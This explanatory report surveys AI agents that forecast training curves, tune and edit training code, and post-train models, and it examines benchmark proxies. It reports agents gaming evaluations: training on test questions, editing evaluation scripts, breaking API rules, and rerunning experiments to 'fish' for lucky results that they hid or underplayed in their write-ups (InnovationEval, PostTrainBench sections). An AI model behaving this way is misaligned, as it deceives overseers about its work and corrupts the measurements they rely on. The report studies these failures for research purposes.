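| Best curve-fitting method | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Language models predict loss curves little better than a curve-fitting method that uses only the curve so far. These curves are smooth, and most of their later course can be predicted from the first fifth. Reward curves in reinforcement learning are much noisier, and giving the models the experiment's description and code helped there, raising Claude Opus 5's skill from 0.33 to 0.43. Some language models still did worse than repeating the last value. Runs shared by individual users were hard for every method to predict, mainly because their logs contained few measurements.

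To choose an intervention, a supervisor also has to predict what changing a setting will do. The strongest models can recognize some of these effects. Given two complete curves and two sets of settings, they matched them correctly 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But they made poor use of this ability when forecasting. When the team asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to continue a partial curve under each of two settings, the forecast for the setting actually used was closer to the real curve only about half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol mostly extended the partial curve and made little use of the setting.

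The two models did better when the prompt described a specific change that had not yet taken effect. The team trained 72 small language models and, in half of them, froze the weights that represent each token from step 150 onwards. In all 36 pairs, both models correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098, close to the measured 0.116. However, all 36 pairs tested the same change, so a single fact, that freezing these weights raises the loss, was enough to get them all right.

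### Warnings that come too late

Predicting failure was harder. The team took 100 runs that had failed and 200 similar healthy ones. They showed the forecasters a stretch of each failed run that ended shortly before the failure, and the same stretch of the healthy runs. With 2% of the run left before the failure, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could tell a failing run from a healthy one about 73% of the time. With 10% left, this fell to between 61% and 67%. The gradient norm in the *K2-Horizon* flagship gave a similarly late warning, within ten steps of a spike.

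In a more realistic test, each monitor checked the runs at up to four points and was allowed a false alarm on one healthy run in five. The language models caught between 22% and 36% of the failures. The best monitor, a conventional statistical model (a set of decision trees) that used only features of the curves, caught 41%. The team left out one rule that did better, because it used a measurement that also defined many of the failures.

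A monitor this weak would be of little use for stopping runs automatically. If one run in ten fails, then among 1,000 runs a monitor that catches 36% of failures gives 36 correct alarms and 180 false ones. Cutting the learning rate unnecessarily does less harm than stopping a healthy run, but a supervisor that acted on every alarm would still intervene mostly in runs that needed no help. The language models and the decision trees had similar difficulty, so the logged curves may not contain the information they needed. The team suggests also examining gradients, data, outputs and checkpoints, as a researcher would. AutoRL's agents already examine some of these.

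### Learning from past runs

The forecasting skill can be trained. The team fine-tuned open models with 2 and 9 billion weights on up to 8,727 public runs, using a little over one GPU-hour per model. On loss curves, the larger model scored 0.73 for pretraining and 0.71 for fine-tuning, level with the best general language models. These models learn to imitate what happened in past runs rather than what researchers decided to do about it.

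The same approach failed on reward curves. The 9-billion-weight model did slightly worse than repeating the last value after training on 918 runs, and much worse after training on all 8,727. Most of the extra runs were pretraining runs, and training on their smooth curves may have made the model's reward predictions worse. A small trained language model isn't necessarily the best choice for losses either. On 129 newer runs, the 2-billion-weight model scored 0.72, while decision trees trained on past runs scored 0.76.

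A general model can use past runs without further training. Adding the complete curves of three related runs to the prompt reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39%, while adding three random runs made almost no difference. Letting the models run code and search the literature also helped little, and cost up to 18 times as much as a single answer. A laboratory that wants a better supervisor may therefore gain more from keeping detailed, searchable records of its runs than from giving the model more time per answer.

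Forecasts can already help with the simple decision of whether to let a run continue. In *LLMZero* (2026), which applies this to reinforcement learning, one agent proposes settings for the next run, and another compares plots of the current run with the best so far and decides whether to stop it. Tea Leaves replayed ten sets of pretraining runs, showed GPT-5.6 Sol the first 20% of each run, and kept only the run it expected to finish best in each set. The gap between the chosen run's final result and the best in its set averaged no more than 1% of the set's spread of results. Selecting the runs that were ahead at that point would have required keeping a quarter to a half of them to do as well, and the forecasts reduced the training needed by 34% to 43%. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the forecasts did no better than keeping the runs that were ahead.

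## Autoresearch: agents that edit training code, compared with classical tuning

AI Training Manager lets a language model change a fixed list of settings during a run. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, published autoresearch, a program that lets a language model rewrite the whole training script between runs. The model can therefore change the network's design or the optimiser as well as the learning rate. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days on a small language model and found 20 changes that improved its training.

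### One cycle

Every experiment trains a network for five minutes on one processor and measures its loss on validation text in bits per byte. The usual loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the software splits text into tokens. Converting the total loss to bits and dividing by the length of the text in bytes removes that dependence. For example, a loss of 3.0 per token is 3.0 / ln 2, or 4.33 bits. If the average token is 4.4 bytes long, this is 0.98 bits per byte.

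Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, rebuilt this loop and published the prompt they used. The prompt contains the best script so far, its score and a history of earlier experiments. The model may change anything in the script, but not the separate file that prepares the data. The prompt also includes a warning that a network too large for the processor's memory will crash, and a request for simple code. The model returns a one-line description of its change and a complete new script.

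Suppose the best score so far is 0.991, and the model halves the batch from 524,288 tokens to 262,144 so that more updates fit into five minutes. If the run scores 0.987, the new script replaces the old one. If the model then doubles a learning rate and gets 0.989, the program returns to the script that scored 0.987, but the failed attempt stays in the history.

The time limit makes speed part of the score, because faster code leaves time for more updates. It also ties the result to one kind of processor and to a very short run.

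### Nine tuning methods with the same budget

Some critics told Karpathy that with autoresearch he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning that large companies have used for years. According to Kahn, Karpathy answered that older methods for searching over network designs were useless by comparison, because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments.

Ferreira and colleagues compared autoresearch with classical tuning methods. They ran each of nine methods three times, with different random seeds, and gave each run 24 hours of training time to tune a language model with about 50 million weights. A program extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's script, including depth, width, batch size and four learning rates, and the researchers chose a range for each. Unlike OptFormer, none of the methods had learned from past tuning studies.

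The four classical methods are random search, TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES. Random search and TPE also supplied records for BBO-Pile. TPE favours settings similar to the best past ones. SMAC fits a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to past results and uses its predictions to choose the next trial. CMA-ES draws trials from a normal distribution centred on one configuration, then moves the distribution towards the better results and widens it in directions that have worked.

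Another four rely on a language model. Two are versions of LLAMBO, in which the language model replaces the usual statistical model for predicting how candidate settings would score. The third is a restricted agent that proposes values for the 14 settings, and the fourth is the code agent, which follows Karpathy's loop. The ninth method, Centaur, combines a language model with CMA-ES. The main comparison used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, and the team also tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in two of the methods. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the best scores from the three searches.

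| Method | Best bits per byte | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code agent, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code agent, Qwen | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original design | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
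| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, library version | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Restricted agent, Qwen | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

The restricted agent barely improved on Karpathy's starting settings, which scored about 0.991. Its average step from one trial to the next was about a seventh as long as TPE's, so it stayed close to where it began. LLAMBO had the opposite problem and ran out of memory about as often as random search. The library version, unlike the original design, hides failed trials from the model that predicts scores, which may explain its failures. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models of this size have trouble keeping track of a search. That seems right for the model they used, although they had switched off its step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped.

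They also conclude that code editing does not close the gap to classical methods, even with Opus 4.6, but the results don't really support this. The code agent with Opus 4.6 was ahead of SMAC and CMA-ES, and only 0.0002 behind TPE, which is less than a tenth of the spread among the agent's own three searches. So it tied with the best classical method, and newer models may well do better. The classical methods were much faster than the code agent with Qwen, finding a configuration about as good roughly four times as fast. Their actual advantage is larger, because the comparison leaves out the time Qwen spent writing its answers.

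### Sharing the search with CMA-ES

In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes a configuration for every trial. On 30% of trials, the language model receives the proposal along with the centre, size and shape of the cloud CMA-ES samples from, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. The model can replace the proposal, and Qwen always did. CMA-ES learns from all the results, including those of the model's proposals.

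In one search, CMA-ES proposed processing 61 sequences at a time with a total batch of 133,143 tokens. Qwen changed these to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. It also switched to a form of attention that needs less memory and raised one learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3, and the run set a new best score for that search. Overall, Qwen's trials made up 32% of the search but 25% of its improvements, so they were slightly less productive than CMA-ES's. They may still have helped indirectly, by leading CMA-ES to better regions of the search space.

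Giving the language model more control made the results worse. When Qwen made 80% of the proposals, the average score was 0.9902, much worse than CMA-ES alone. A model with only 0.8 billion weights reached 0.9744 when it made 10% of the proposals, almost matching Opus 4.6 at 30%. These tests used only two seeds each, but they suggest that the model's share of the trials matters about as much as the choice of model.

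### Settings or structure

A code-editing agent is more useful than a classical tuner if it finds improvements that aren't in any list of settings. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, argues that agents do find them. Two language models, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam video. In the final-stage experiments that Li could analyse, the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variance in scores, and all other settings explained 6%.

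That 94% is a share of the variance in scores between experiments, not of the agents' improvement. If half the experiments use a poor network that scores 0.5 and half use a good one that scores 0.9, the choice of network explains nearly all the variance, even if the agents knew from the start which was better. The figure also depends on how often the agents tried each network. When Li took ten experiments from each group, the share fell to 50%.

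Most of the effect came from choosing which of six pretrained networks should turn the video into features. V-JEPA 2, the only one trained on video, did far better than the others. Among experiments that used it, the design of the next part of the network explained only 3.5% of the variance. A classical method can make this choice too, and the best results of Li's random search also used V-JEPA 2.

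The largest jumps in the agents' best score came from fixing bugs. For much of the project, the software ignored which loss function and which method of combining video frames the agents chose, so they were comparing settings that had no effect. It also evaluated 8,730 experiments on contaminated test data. As people fixed four such bugs, the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.925.

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about where the gains came from. Each agent specialised in one part of the training code, such as the optimiser or the data, and the agents shared a record of all trials.

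| Task | Start | End | Trials | Changes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best language model that fits in 16 megabytes (bits per byte) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 900 | 36 |
| Small language model with a time limit (CORE test score, higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 200 | 5 |
| Image classifier, time to reach 96% accuracy | 26.36 s | 25.15 s | 97 | 4 |

Agents working on architecture submitted 13.1% of the trials. Ning and colleagues call this a lower bound on structural changes, because other specialists also rewrote code. But the figure includes failed trials, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain came from structural changes.

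Structural changes and changes to numerical settings are hard to separate in the language model task with a time limit. One agent rewrote the attention code to run faster, and later agents used the time saved to train on more data, raising the target from 12 tokens per weight to 100 and then 130. The first increase produced over half of the total gain. It changed only one number, but it may have depended on the structural change to the attention code. Faster attention alone is unlikely to have freed enough time for so much extra data, so the starting recipe probably left much of its time limit unused. The last structural change, a new term in the output layer, added only 0.0003 to the total gain.

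For the image classifier, the agents removed validation checks used only for logging, shortened the schedule and raised the learning rate. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that their agents combined known techniques and invented nothing on the scale of the transformer.

On the 16-megabyte task, agents with the shared record found 16 improvements in 200 trials, while agents told only the current best score found 3. A single agent with the record found 14, so the record apparently mattered more than specialisation.

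Stronger models may be moving beyond tuning. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar image-classifier task on which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Anthropic's later Fable model introduced new ideas. Whether a change counts as tuning a setting or altering the network's structure depends partly on definition. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, gave a coding agent 16 processors and found that the network's width mattered more than any single hyperparameter, but Ferreira and colleagues include width in their list of 14 settings.

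### Lucky scores on the same validation data

Autoresearch decides whether to keep each change after a single five-minute run. If rerunning the same script with new seeds gives scores with a standard deviation of about 0.001, the best of 100 changes that do nothing will look 0.0025 better than the original on average. Noise of that size could not explain TPE's total gain of 0.014 over the starting settings, but it could easily explain the 0.0005 difference between TPE and Centaur with Qwen, since each search reports the best of several hundred trials. A lucky score also becomes the score that later changes must beat, so the program may reject changes that help.

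*PACE* (2026) measured how often this happens when language-model agents modify themselves instead of a training script. When the agents kept every change that scored better, they accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were not real improvements. Statistical tests reduced the number of accepted changes to less than one per run. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) tested two other methods of improving agents. It reran every version from 16 searches with eight attempts per task instead of the one used during the searches, and found that the recorded scores had risen but the agents' ability had not. Validation loss is probably less noisy than these agents' scores, so the share of false improvements in autoresearch may be much lower.

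Retraining can confirm a large improvement even when it doesn't reproduce the best score. *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) retrained two agent-designed networks for a physics equation ten times each. One network's error during the search, 0.00066, was lower than in any of its retrainings, while the other's was close to its retraining average. After retraining, both still had errors more than 100 times smaller than the baseline's.

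Some newer systems check whether an improvement could be due to chance before they accept a change. *AutoScientists* (2026) estimates σ, the standard deviation between runs of identical code. It accepts an improvement larger than 2σ at once, and a smaller one only if a second run with a new seed also beats the current best. This test is loose because the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. A useless change therefore has about an 8% chance of being accepted without a second run, if the current best's score is also from a random run. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) is stricter at the end of a search, when it reruns the top candidates on seeds that were not used to choose them.

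If a change happens to suit the particular validation data, only testing on fresh data can reveal it, not rerunning with new seeds. In Li's project, the rank correlation between validation and test scores was 0.71, so the order of the configurations carried over only partly to the test set. The validation set had only about 150 videos, and overfitting to a large body of validation text should be slower.

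### Longer runs and larger models

The best evidence that autoresearch's changes transfer is Karpathy's own test, in which applying all 20 to a larger model cut its training time by 11%. He measured this as "time to GPT-2", which nanochat's *Leaderboard* page defines as the time eight processors need to beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 evaluations. The larger model takes far longer than five minutes to train, and the agent had optimised validation loss rather than these evaluations, so the gain cannot be just a product of lucky seeds or of one validation set. But Karpathy tested the changes together, so some may have had no effect or done harm, and the larger model was still small.

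In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents use training runs of about 30 minutes to look for ways to reduce faults such as deception in language models. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Neither test covers the changes most likely to fail. A learning rate or schedule that works best in a five-minute run may be wrong for a five-day run, for the reasons Wu and colleagues gave, while faster attention code should help in both. No published study appears to have tested each accepted change separately by retraining with new seeds, longer runs and larger models.

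### From tuning to invention

The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a new way of training a language model after pretraining. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes this test, InnovationEval. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with SDPO, a method in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

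Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it slowed training considerably, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both agents also deliberately exploited the selection problem by repeating near-identical runs and keeping the best results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns. Epoch AI had to examine the agents' work to find the resulting gains, which it then excluded.

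A lack of ideas explains only part of the low scores. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently learned about SDPO in training but still failed to match it. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad results. Fable 5 also failed to match SDPO when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

InnovationEval has so far used only one human invention, which was successful. Most research ideas fail, and a human researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO might not have matched it either. It would be fairer to compare the agents with several researchers given the same task and budget.

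## PostTrainBench and RSI-Prime: agents that train models and the scores they optimise

In InnovationEval, agents had to invent a new way to improve a pretrained language model. Improving a pretrained model is called post-training, and researchers mostly do it with existing methods. They collect examples of good answers, choose a learning rate and batch size, fine-tune the model, test it and try again. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents can do this alone by scoring the models the agents produce. Two other teams have since trained agents to imitate successful runs. All three projects use a benchmark score as a proxy for model quality, and some agents raised that score by breaking the rules.

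### Ten hours, one processor and a benchmark

Each agent receives a base model (one that has only been pretrained), a target benchmark, one H100 GPU and internet access. It has ten hours and gets no starter code or training data. It can test its model on the benchmark any number of times with a supplied script. Its score is the benchmark score of the one model it submits at the end. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations.

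The overall result is a weighted average. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to

1 / (score of the official instruction-tuned models − score of the base models)

The gap is 27.5 points on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 66.6 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A point on AIME therefore counts 2.4 times as much as a point on GSM8K. AIME has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points to the AIME score.

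In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% and the official versions 51.1%. Showing the base models a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, gave 18.1%, so much of the agents' improvement probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, the base models scored 8.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

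Agents beat the official models on a few narrow targets. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67%. Rank and colleagues point out that Google was training a general assistant, while the agent was training for one test. The agent followed the rules, but few people would choose its model over Google's.

Newer agents do much better. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports results for version 1.2 of the benchmark, which has six tasks and drops function calling. Claude Fable 5.1 started from the Qwen3-4B base model, which scores 15.49, and trained it to 53.68. The official version of Qwen3-4B scores 61.23.

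### Which rules the agents broke

The prompt forbids training on test questions, changing the evaluation script, and fine-tuning or submitting any model other than the one supplied. Some benchmarks need OpenAI's paid API for grading, and agents may not use it for anything else. Agents broke each of these rules at least once, although they changed the evaluation code only in early trials with a simpler prompt.

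Another language model reads the code from each run and judges whether the agent cheated. In an extended set of runs, it flagged five agents a total of 23 times for training on test material. Some agents had loaded the test questions directly, and others had written close copies of them into data they described as synthetic. Opus 4.6 received 12 of the flags in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and had no flags.

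Agents sometimes broke rules they knew. One agent wrote that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's API to generate training data, but did so about four and a half hours later, after several failed training runs. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

A flagged run gets the base model's score, which can change an agent's results a lot. Eight of Opus 4.6's flags were for HumanEval, a coding test on which it had 12 runs. If each flag belonged to a different run, two thirds of those runs got the base score. That would explain why Opus 4.6, the best agent overall, averaged only 24.7% on HumanEval, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 42.4%.

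The boundary between cheating and ordinary development isn't always clear. The judge's instructions let agents read the test questions but not train on them. Some agents looked at which questions their model got wrong and wrote training examples to target those weaknesses. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination, but researchers routinely do much the same with validation data.

### Adjusting a strategy without replacing it

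*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 PostTrainBench runs to see how agents respond to their results. It separated adjustments, such as a new learning rate or a bug fix, from changes of strategy, meaning a different training method, source of data or sequence of stages. Agents changed strategy between consecutive training experiments only 74 times out of 3,557 (2.1%).

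The starting strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Most Claude Code runs began by fine-tuning all the weights, while about 90% of OpenAI Codex runs began with a method that trains only a small number of them.

The low rate alone doesn't show a fault, since staying with a good strategy is sensible. Lim and colleagues therefore ran further tests. In one, a second agent examined the trained models and made suggestions. The main agent adopted all 22 suggestions about settings and implementation and none of the 21 about strategy. In another, a person told the agent partway through to switch strategy, and the team compared the result with letting the agent continue by itself from the same checkpoint with the same time left. Switching gave a better model on all three benchmarks tested, by up to 17.44 points.

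That comparison is good evidence that the agents were missing better options. But a person chose the new strategy, so it doesn't show that agents would benefit from switching strategies more often on their own. Lim and colleagues also call the agents reliable at carrying out their plans. That seems generous, since only 900 of the 1,338 runs contained a training experiment the team could verify.

### RSI-Prime: filtering runs and masking decisions

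The RSI-Prime dataset contains 350 complete runs by AI agents, each on a different benchmark. A run includes the agent's plans, code, training experiments, test results and failed attempts. Zheng and colleagues used the runs to train GLM-5.3, an open language model, to do the same kind of work.

To enter the dataset, a run had to pass PostTrainBench's four rule-checking judges and improve its model enough that

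(submitted score − base score) / (official score − base score) > 0.5

If the base model scores 20% and the official version scores 60%, a submitted model that scores 45% gets (45 − 20)/(60 − 20), or about 0.63, and its run qualifies. A submitted model that scores 38% gets 0.45, which is too low to qualify.

A run that ends well can still contain bad decisions. In one such run, the agent waited for the results of an evaluation that had never started. Zheng and colleagues therefore identified about 90,000 decisions in the runs. They used GLM-5.3 to assess three times whether the agent had interpreted the evidence correctly, made a reasonable choice and carried it out properly, and took the majority verdict on each question. By the team's summary measure, 92% of the decisions were high quality.

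The training loss leaves out the decisions that failed this check:

loss = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | everything before xₜ)

Here xₜ is a token the agent wrote and p is the probability that the model being trained gives it. The mask mₜ is 1 if the model should imitate the token and 0 if it should not. All tokens in a message share the same mask value, and one bad decision sets it to 0. For example, a message that picks a suitable dataset but also starts a faulty evaluation is masked entirely. Masked messages stay in the input, so the model can learn how the agent recovered from a mistake without learning to make it. Masking removed about a quarter of the text from the loss.

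The table shows the results with Qwen3-4B as the base model. Full imitation trains on everything the agents wrote, and selective imitation uses the mask.

| Benchmark | Weight | GLM-5.3 before training | Full imitation | Selective imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 24% | 14.44 | 25.33 | 26.67 |
| GPQA (science) | 24% | 28.94 | 32.14 | 33.93 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 20% | 23.58 | 47.77 | 50.21 |
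| HumanEval (coding) | 11% | 79.27 | 78.66 | 83.54 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10% | 83.65 | 87.72 | 89.69 |
| Arena-Hard (writing) | 10% | 38.46 | 43.05 | 49.50 |
| Weighted average | | 36.56 | 45.61 | 48.24 |

Zheng and colleagues disclose that the training data contain material related to HumanEval, so its score may be inflated. Without HumanEval, and with the other weights rescaled, the averages are about 31.0, 41.3 and 43.7, so the overlap explains little of the improvement.

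The evidence for masking is weaker than the evidence for imitation. Zheng and colleagues say they averaged scores over three runs only for the untrained agent. Its three scores on the writing benchmark ranged from 25.79 to 52.57. The spread between runs across all six benchmarks implies that the weighted average from a single set of runs has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If the trained agents vary as much, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The 2.63-point gain from masking could then easily be due to chance, although selective imitation scored higher on all six benchmarks, which is encouraging. The gain of about 9 points from full imitation is much too large to be due to chance.

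The team also tried other masks. Leaving out messages with failed commands gave an average of 45.12, and keeping only the steps rated most important to the task gave 43.21, both below full imitation. Yet agents trained with these masks made decisions that passed the quality check 92% and 90% of the time, compared with 87% after full imitation. Decisions that look better to a judge therefore do not always lead to better models.

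These agents make far more choices than a learning-rate controller does. Evaluation and diagnosis account for 38% of the recorded decisions and data preparation for 27%. Choices about the training itself, including the optimiser's settings, make up only 9%. A better benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the agent got better at setting a learning rate.

### RSI-Dojo: what each filter contributes

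Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, also trained agents by filtered imitation. They built 281 tasks from published datasets and recorded stronger language models working on them. One filter removed runs with cheating or common mistakes, such as repeatedly trying new settings without looking at any wrong answers. Another removed runs that had not measurably improved the model being trained. After filtering, 324 runs remained.

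Training on these raised a model with 35 billion weights from 13.08 to 29.95 on version 1.1 of PostTrainBench, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.80. Scores on version 1.2 are not comparable because the tasks differ. The team tested the filters on a shorter version of the benchmark, where 0 means no better than the base model and 100 means as good as the official one. The agent scored 5.80 before training, 30.66 with only the behaviour filter, 26.13 with only the improvement filter and 53.29 with both. Although the shorter version has just 12 tasks, these gaps are large, and they suggest that good results and good conduct are separate information about a run and that a demonstration needs both.

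The filter also dropped many hard mathematics problems from the original tasks, because the recorded runs on them rarely improved the model. Gao and colleagues think losing these problems is why the trained agent did badly on AIME.

Gao and colleagues also found that some agents raised scores by having a larger language model write the training answers (distillation). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the best agent they tested, did this in 10 of 28 runs. The rules allowed it, but they regard it as a relatively simple way to increase a score. Distillation works especially well on HealthBench and the writing test. HealthBench accounts for nearly half of RSI-Prime's total gain, so it would be worth checking how much of that gain came from distillation.

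### The general argument about proxies

The trouble with optimising a proxy does not depend on language models or on cheating. The argument has four premises:

1. A researcher wants something that is hard to measure directly, such as a generally useful model.
2. A measurable score tends to be higher for better models, but it also depends on other things, such as luck and the particular questions in the test.
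3. The researcher, or a system working for them, compares many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. A candidate can come first because it is better, because the other influences happened to favour it, or both.

The winner's score will therefore usually overstate how good the winner is, and the overstatement tends to grow as the search gets wider. The winner may still be good, and the researcher may still have been right to consider the score.

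The third premise is clearly true of current practice. The RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on testing language models, says that every training choice in the course, including hyperparameters, is based on benchmark scores. The second premise is a matter of degree. *In open RLVR, improvement depends on the instrument* reports a small experiment in which rewarding a model only for the format of its answers raised correct formatting from 44% to 100% while accuracy fell from 23% to 2.5%. Correct formatting was presumably a fair sign of a competent answer until training optimised it directly.

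A proxy can also fail in a way that is harder to notice. Many laboratories fine-tune a model on examples and then apply reinforcement learning, and the score after the first stage serves as a proxy for the model's quality after the second. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* shows that a higher first-stage score does not reliably lead to a better final model, and sometimes leads to a much worse one. The loss a few steps ahead is a similar proxy for the loss at the end of a run.

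### One hundred candidates

A simple model shows how large the exaggeration can be. Suppose an agent trains 100 candidate models. Each has a true value V and a measurement error E. Both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and all are independent. The agent sees only the score

S = V + E

The variances add, so the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 independent standard normal values averages about 2.51. The winning score therefore averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55.

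The true value and the error contribute equally to the variance of the score. On average, half of any given score is therefore true value and half is error:

expected V, given S = S / 2

The winner's true value therefore averages about 1.77, half its score. Picking at random would average 0 and picking with perfect measurements would average 2.51, so the search is well worth doing even though it overstates the winner's value.

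With 10,000 candidates, the winner's score averages about 5.45 and its true value about 2.72. The larger search still finds better models, but the gap between score and true value has grown from 1.77 to 2.72.

This happens in PostTrainBench without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose an agent has ten checkpoints that would each solve 20% of AIME-style problems in the long run. On 30 problems, the standard deviation of each score is about 7 percentage points, and the best of the ten would score about 31% on average. The final evaluation runs the chosen model again, which removes any luck in how it worded its answers. But if the agent's script used the same 30 problems, the final score can still be too high because the chosen checkpoint happens to suit them.

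### How rule-breaking differs from selection

Now suppose that each of the 100 candidates has a 1% chance of having trained on the test answers, which adds 10 to its score and nothing to its true value. There is a 63% chance that at least one candidate has done so, and such a candidate will nearly always win because the search selects the highest score. Even rare cheating therefore lowers the expected true value of the winner from 1.77 to about 0.8.

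The two problems need different remedies. If the error is random, remeasuring the winner with fresh errors gives the correct average, 1.77. But remeasuring the cheating candidate on the same questions gives another inflated score, because it still has the answers. Testing it on new questions or reading its training code would expose the cheating.

Intent can blur the difference, as with the deliberate reruns in InnovationEval. It was not legitimate to present the luckiest run as an improvement, even though each run was legitimate on its own.

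### Does imitation avoid the problem?

An imitator is trained to copy good work and is never rewarded for the benchmark score, so its training gives it no incentive to invent new ways of cheating. This is an advantage over reinforcement learning on the score, but the score still affects imitation in three ways.

Filters select demonstrations by score. Suppose agents produce 1,000 runs and cheat in 100 of them. All the cheating runs pass the improvement filter, but only 40% of the 900 honest ones do. The filtered set then has 100 cheating runs and 360 honest ones, so the share of cheating has risen from 10% to 22%. A judge that catches 80% of the cheating brings the share down to about 5%. A judge that catches only half leaves it at 12%, which is worse than before any filtering. (These figures assume that the judge never rejects an honest run.)

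The filters therefore depend heavily on the judges, which are also proxies. In RSI-Prime, GLM-5.3 assessed the decisions used to train it. If it fails to detect some kind of mistake, it will approve demonstrations of that mistake and then learn from them. It may also learn to make decisions that it would approve, which are not always good ones.

An agent trained on demonstrations also picks up the habits of whoever made them. If the demonstrators change strategy in only 2% of cases, the agent has few examples of changing strategy to learn from. Gao and colleagues found a clear case of this problem. Their demonstrations contained no distillation, and the trained agent did poorly on the writing test, where large gains often depend on distillation. Selecting an agent's best runs cannot supply a method that the agent never tries. An agent trained to imitate people would pick up their habits in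 the same way, and matching a person's choice is only a proxy for making a good one.

Finally, a trained imitator still works towards a score in use. In PostTrainBench, it is prompted to get the best result it can on the benchmark, and it chooses among its own checkpoints by testing them. So the selection effect in the 100-candidate example applies to it as much as to any other agent.

### Hidden tests

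*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four hours to rewrite a research project's training code, with a quick test to guide them. The team then ran the submitted code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with an evaluator that the agents could not use. In 124 of 290 attempts, the new code did worse than the original.

Some of those agents may have improved the quick test at the expense of the final one, while others may have written poor code. The design prevents agents from choosing among candidates by the final score, but it does not fully separate the data, because Chi and colleagues took both tests from the same source on some tasks. They also score the last three checkpoints and keep the best, which brings back a little selection.

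Hidden tests help with both lucky scores and memorised answers, and are probably the most effective remedy for the effort. They do not help when the test measures too narrow a skill. A model trained only to call functions will also do well on hidden questions about calling functions, and only a test of other skills will show what it has lost. A hidden test also becomes less reliable each time researchers use its results to choose the next version, because they are then selecting for high scores on that test.

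### Rule checks

The American standards agency NIST advises evaluators to close loopholes in their tasks and state the rules clearly in the prompt. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to the test environment cut the rate of cheating by 88%, or 5.7 percentage points, without reducing success on the tasks. That implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on versions that were harder to solve honestly.

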